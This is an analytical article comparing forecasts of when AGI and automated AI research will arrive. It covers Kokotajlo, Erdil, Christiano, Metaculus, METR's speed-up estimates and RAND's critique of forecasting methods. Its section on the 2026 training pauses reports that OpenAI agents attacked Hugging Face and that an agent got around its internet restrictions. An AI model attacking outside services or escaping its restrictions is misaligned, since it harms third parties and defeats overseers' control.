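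Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback, is nearly as alarmed. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself when Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him on 16 November (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026). The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* quotes Patel's own forecast. The newest forecasts are in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), which brought together Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who expects slower progress, on 27 November.

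The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, published his forecast dates in June in *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten. Nearly 2,000 forecasters have answered each of two Metaculus questions, the harder of which also requires a robot to assemble a model car. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May. Kahn reported Hassabis's view in January. Andrej Karpathy and Ilya Sutskever, two of OpenAI's founders, gave their views on Patel's podcast in late 2025.

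| Forecaster | Date | Event | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Nov 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | Nov 2026 | AI that can do all white-collar work | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano | Nov 2026 | AI much better than people at almost everything | No slowdown | About 1 in 3 within a year |
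| Patel | Nov 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | None stated | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Nov 2026 | Full automation | None stated | Median 2040 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | None | Median August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | None | Median October 2032 |
| Alexander | June 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | None stated | Median 2034 |
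| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Spring 2026 | AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical job | AGI arrives before 2100 | Median 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Spring 2026 | Same | Same | Median 2050 |
| Hassabis | Jan 2026 | AI with every human cognitive ability | Perhaps one or two breakthroughs | 5 to 10 years |
| Sutskever | Nov 2025 | AI that learns as well as a person, then becomes superhuman | None stated | 5 to 20 years |
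| Karpathy | Oct 2025 | AI that can do any economically valuable task | None stated | About 10 years |

The institute's experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%, so their median of 2050 means roughly a 40% chance by that year, rather than the 50% a median would normally imply. Their demanding definition can't fully explain their later date, because the harder Metaculus question includes a physical test and its median is still 18 years earlier. The two groups must also disagree about how fast AI is improving.

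Hassabis's estimates differ, but they could all reflect a median in the early 2030s with a wide margin of error. He gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving "within the decade", which could mean by 2030 or by 2036, and elsewhere said "five to 10 years". Tom's Guide has also reported him as saying that human-level AI could arrive by 2028.

Alexander separates the date when AI could do the work from the date when it does. He gives a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs less than ten years after it becomes able to do 90% of them. If both of his medians are right, offices could still employ most of their current staff in the early 2040s.

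### How the AI Futures Project changed its mind

The AI Futures Project's dates have moved both earlier and later since *AI 2027*. Its *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. Kokotajlo's own prediction was then "around 2030", and the new model's date for superintelligence was 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*.

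By August 2026, forecast dates were moving closer again. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when an Automated Coder would arrive, meaning AI so good at coding that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030. Lifland's 80% interval ran to October 2070.

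Their favourite simple method starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a software engineer. If u is the uplift today, U the uplift of an Automated Coder, and d the time in which u − 1 doubles, then the wait is:

T = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. These estimates imply 4.25 doublings over 21 months, which gives May 2028. The date depends heavily on today's uplift. A METR study had measured it at between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The same formula gives the spring of 2029 if today's uplift is 1.2, and September 2027 if it is 4, the average answer in a survey of Anthropic's staff.

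METR's report on Anthropic appeared less than three months later, and the group inferred from it that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. The new estimate also put reality five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario on this measure, although in August the group had graded overall progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

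Lifland and his co-authors then estimated the arrival of a SAR in several ways.

| Method | What it assumes | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's skill at choosing what to try keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | The speed-up that staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic keeps handing over research tasks at the recent rate | Late 2027 |
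| Uplift per ECI point | Each point on the capabilities index adds more to research speed than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | AI research speeds itself up without more chips | Sometime in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered | AI is already speeding up progress 1.7 times | February 2027 |

The last method uses the group's full simulation to produce many possible histories under different assumptions, and the forecasters keep only those that match METR's estimate. The date moves later if they also require a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026. The research-taste, labour and automation methods leave out further acceleration from AI, so they may be too cautious. However, Lifland and colleagues concede that staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them.

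The six dates are far from independent, so it is less reassuring that they fall within about 18 months of each other. Most rely on reports about Anthropic from its own staff or models, or on METR's assessment of the company. If Anthropic's recent progress was unusual, most of the dates are too early for the same reason.

The filter also mostly takes a very uncertain number as given. METR's range for the whole acceleration is a factor of 1.3 to 3. If AI caused 80% of it, AI's own contribution is between about 1.2 and 2.4. Zvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so the low end would not be surprising.

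Someone who had trusted the August model should also have doubted the new measurement. If a true speed-up of at least 1.7 made METR's report ten times as likely as a smaller speed-up would, the chance that the speed-up is really that large would rise from 4% to 29%. To conclude that it is probably that large, someone would need either stronger evidence or a belief that the old model was badly wrong. The group leans towards thinking the model was badly wrong, but it looked for the error and reached no firm conclusion. It also warned that it had published quickly and might have made mistakes.

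### Objections from people who also take short timelines seriously

Karthik Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings before he changed his mind. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR studied only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from a SAR to AI that beats experts in every field. They think this step will need data from outside AI research, such as medical trial results or years of experience running a factory, and METR's report has no evidence on that.

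This objection weakens the TED-AI forecast more than the SAR forecast. If the chance of a SAR during 2027 is 70%, a 50% chance of TED-AI before 2028 requires a 71% chance that TED-AI follows the SAR by the end of that year. If the SAR arrived in October, it would have less than three months to master law, medicine and everything else.

Tom Davidson, whose 2021 method gave AGI about an 8% chance by 2036, now thinks AI will soon fully automate AI research. But in *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates the timing of this automation from the chance that an intelligence explosion follows. He divides the feedback loop behind an explosion into three links: better AI provides more research labour, more labour produces more effective research, and more effective research produces better AI.

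Davidson thinks METR's report is strong evidence that better AI provides more labour, but he raised his estimate of the other two links only slightly. A doubling of progress rules out the view that a shortage of chips would block any large gain, but chips could still become the limit a little later. Some new methods may also work only in larger training runs, so researchers would never find them without more computing power. Even the conclusion about the doubling holds only if Anthropic did not buy much more computing power for experiments, and Tadepalli thinks it probably did. In a revised version six days later, Davidson added the words "if we take the METR report at face value" to his case for shorter timelines.

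OpenAI's evidence is less dramatic than Anthropic's. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI published richer data than METR could and, on a similar measure, found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress. If AI could double the pace of research wherever companies used it heavily, OpenAI should have seen a larger increase. Anthropic may have better tools or have measured progress in a more flattering way. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real work at OpenAI and Google also suggests more modest progress.

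### Weaknesses in the methods

Sarma and colleagues reviewed the main ways of forecasting AGI for RAND and found problems with all of them. Surveys of researchers are slow, and their results change with the wording of the question. The newest large survey available to RAND in early 2026 dated from 2023, before reasoning models existed. Sarma's team warns that even annual assessments will be too slow if powerful AI arrives in the late 2020s.

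Prediction platforms update every day, but their forecasts for general AI have moved from about 50 years away to about five. A shift that large suggests forecasters had little evidence to begin with. Trend lines depend on benchmarks, but models often reach the top score within two years of a benchmark's release, and the test questions sometimes leak into the training data.

Models based on computing power have influenced investors and governments without the hostile scrutiny that climate models get. RAND wants outsiders to challenge these models' assumptions and check their predictions. The AI Futures Project publishes its assumptions, but its model needs this review as much as the others do.

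Forecasts made in different ways have all moved earlier, which Sarma and colleagues find somewhat reassuring. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because survey respondents, Metaculus users and modellers all see the same new AI systems and read one another's forecasts. Forecasts can also affect the outcome. If enough people believe a SAR will arrive by 2027, investors may speed up its development or governments may stop it.

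RAND suggests watching for events that would make long timelines hard to defend, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks without help, or substantially automating more than half of AI research. By Anthropic's own count, Claude "led" 26% of the company's research in August. If that figure means what it seems to mean, AI could cross the second threshold in 2027.

### What they disagree about

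Some of the disagreement is about how to define AGI, since AI able to do 90% of office jobs could arrive years before AI with the creativity Hassabis requires. But Sarma and colleagues found that people in the same organisations, with similar training and the same data, still predict very different dates.

A more serious disagreement is about whether human-level AI needs a new idea. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed researchers on this for a March 2025 report. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Sceptics often cite the result as a majority against language models.

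The respondents answered by early 2025, within months of the first reasoning models and before coding agents were widely used. At the time, "current approaches" might have meant training larger networks on more text. If so, the majority may well have been right, because much of the progress since then has come from reinforcement learning, tools and better memory. If the phrase covers everything now built around a language model, the 76% made a much bolder claim before seeing what those additions could do.

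The question also wasn't about when AGI would arrive. Needing new ideas would delay AGI a lot only if they took a long time to find. Hassabis thinks one or two breakthroughs may be needed, so he could have answered "unlikely" and still given AGI even odds within a decade. He says AI still needs to learn from a few examples, learn continuously, have better long-term memory, and reason and plan better. Sutskever says much the same about learning, and thinks the field has moved from an age of scaling back to an age of research. Neither man's dates are much later than Karpathy's or Alexander's.

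The pace of AI progress depends on whether advances in AI speed up further AI research. Christiano expects they will, because he has seen something similar in mathematics. *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (BetaKit, 2026) reports his view that AI produced more mathematical advances in October 2026 than in the previous decade. He thinks machine learning is a lot like mathematics, though messier and more dependent on computing power. In his Hinton Lectures, he predicted much faster gains within a year or two as AI automates its own research (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). The comparison with mathematics is least convincing on computing power, since a proof can be checked with little of it and a training method may need thousands of chips.

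Alexander calls compounding one of the biggest unknowns in his own forecast. Nobody has seen what happens when research talent is abundant and chips are scarce, and he thinks progress could "fizzle out" or "go vertical".

Physical skill counts for less in these forecasts than LeCun thinks it should. Most of the definitions in the table leave out manual work, so their dates are not predictions of when a robot will clear the dinner table for a family it has never met. Erdil has a late median, but he expects that by the end of 2027 AI will control robots doing simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

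### The training pauses of 2026

The AI Futures Project and Christiano give dates that assume nobody slows down, but in 2026 companies did slow down a little. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks after its agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. It paused training of its most capable models again in September, when an agent got around its internet restrictions. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer.

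These pauses show that a company will stop when its own systems frighten it, but they were short. Both companies have since produced newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and METR found that Anthropic's progress had doubled in a period that included its pause. Amodei and Altman both said in September that the industry should pace its development, while President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

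A real-world forecast also has to include the chance of a longer pause. If there is a 30% chance of one that lasts past 2027, and TED-AI can't arrive during it, the AI Futures Project's 35–65% falls to about 25–46%. Nothing that happened in 2026 justifies a much larger correction for 2027, though a serious accident could change that quickly.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil

Kokotajlo and Erdil have argued about timelines for years, so comparing their forecasts is a good way to measure these disagreements. On an Epoch AI podcast, Erdil recalled a discussion in November 2023 in which his timelines were about three times as long as Ajeya Cotra's, and hers were about three times as long as Kokotajlo's. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, Erdil expected the automation of all remote work to take about 30 years. His date has since moved about 15 years earlier, if "full automation" in his newer forecast means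 roughly the same thing.

Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, and Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. These dates are for different events, and Patel, who expected a debate, found that the two agreed on a lot. Erdil says their main difference is over the chance of an intelligence explosion in the next three years, which he puts at 10–20% and Kokotajlo puts at over 50%. Erdil doubts that better AI could get ten years of progress out of a fixed pool of chips in about six months.

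A difference of 35 or 40 percentage points in the chance of an explosion can move a median by more than a decade. Suppose an explosion would bring full automation by the end of 2029, and that without one, full automation has the same chance of arriving in each later year if it hasn't arrived already. If Erdil gives an explosion a 15% chance and his median is the end of 2040, that yearly chance is 4.7%. The next table changes only the chance of an explosion.

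| Chance of an explosion by the end of 2029 | Median for full automation |
|---|---|
| 15% | 2040 |
| 30% | 2036 |
| 40% | 2033 |
| 50% or more | 2029 or earlier |

If Erdil adopted Kokotajlo's view of compounding and changed nothing else, his median would fall by about 11 years. The other two years of the gap arise because the two forecasts are for different events, and AI could automate AI research some time before it automates everything else.

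This assumes that robots follow quickly. If full automation includes manual work, and building enough capable robots takes another five years even after an explosion, Kokotajlo's median for full automation would be about 2034, while Erdil's would stay at 2040.

| Source of the 13-year gap | If robots follow at once | If robots take five more years |
|---|---|---|
| Different events | 2 years | 2 years |
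| Physical work | 0 years | 5 years |
| Whether AI research compounds | 11 years | 6 years |

The table has no row for the need for a new idea because Kokotajlo treats that as part of the question about compounding. He doesn't deny that current systems have serious weaknesses, but he expects those such as their need for so much data to "melt away" once AI speeds up the research. There is also no row for a pause, because Kokotajlo's date is based on there being no substantial pause and Erdil thinks it is too early to call for one. If the comparison were with LeCun instead of Erdil, the need for a new idea would probably explain more of the gap between the forecasts than any other factor, but LeCun has given no probabilities to calculate with.

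For 2027, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects the laundry robots and AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games.
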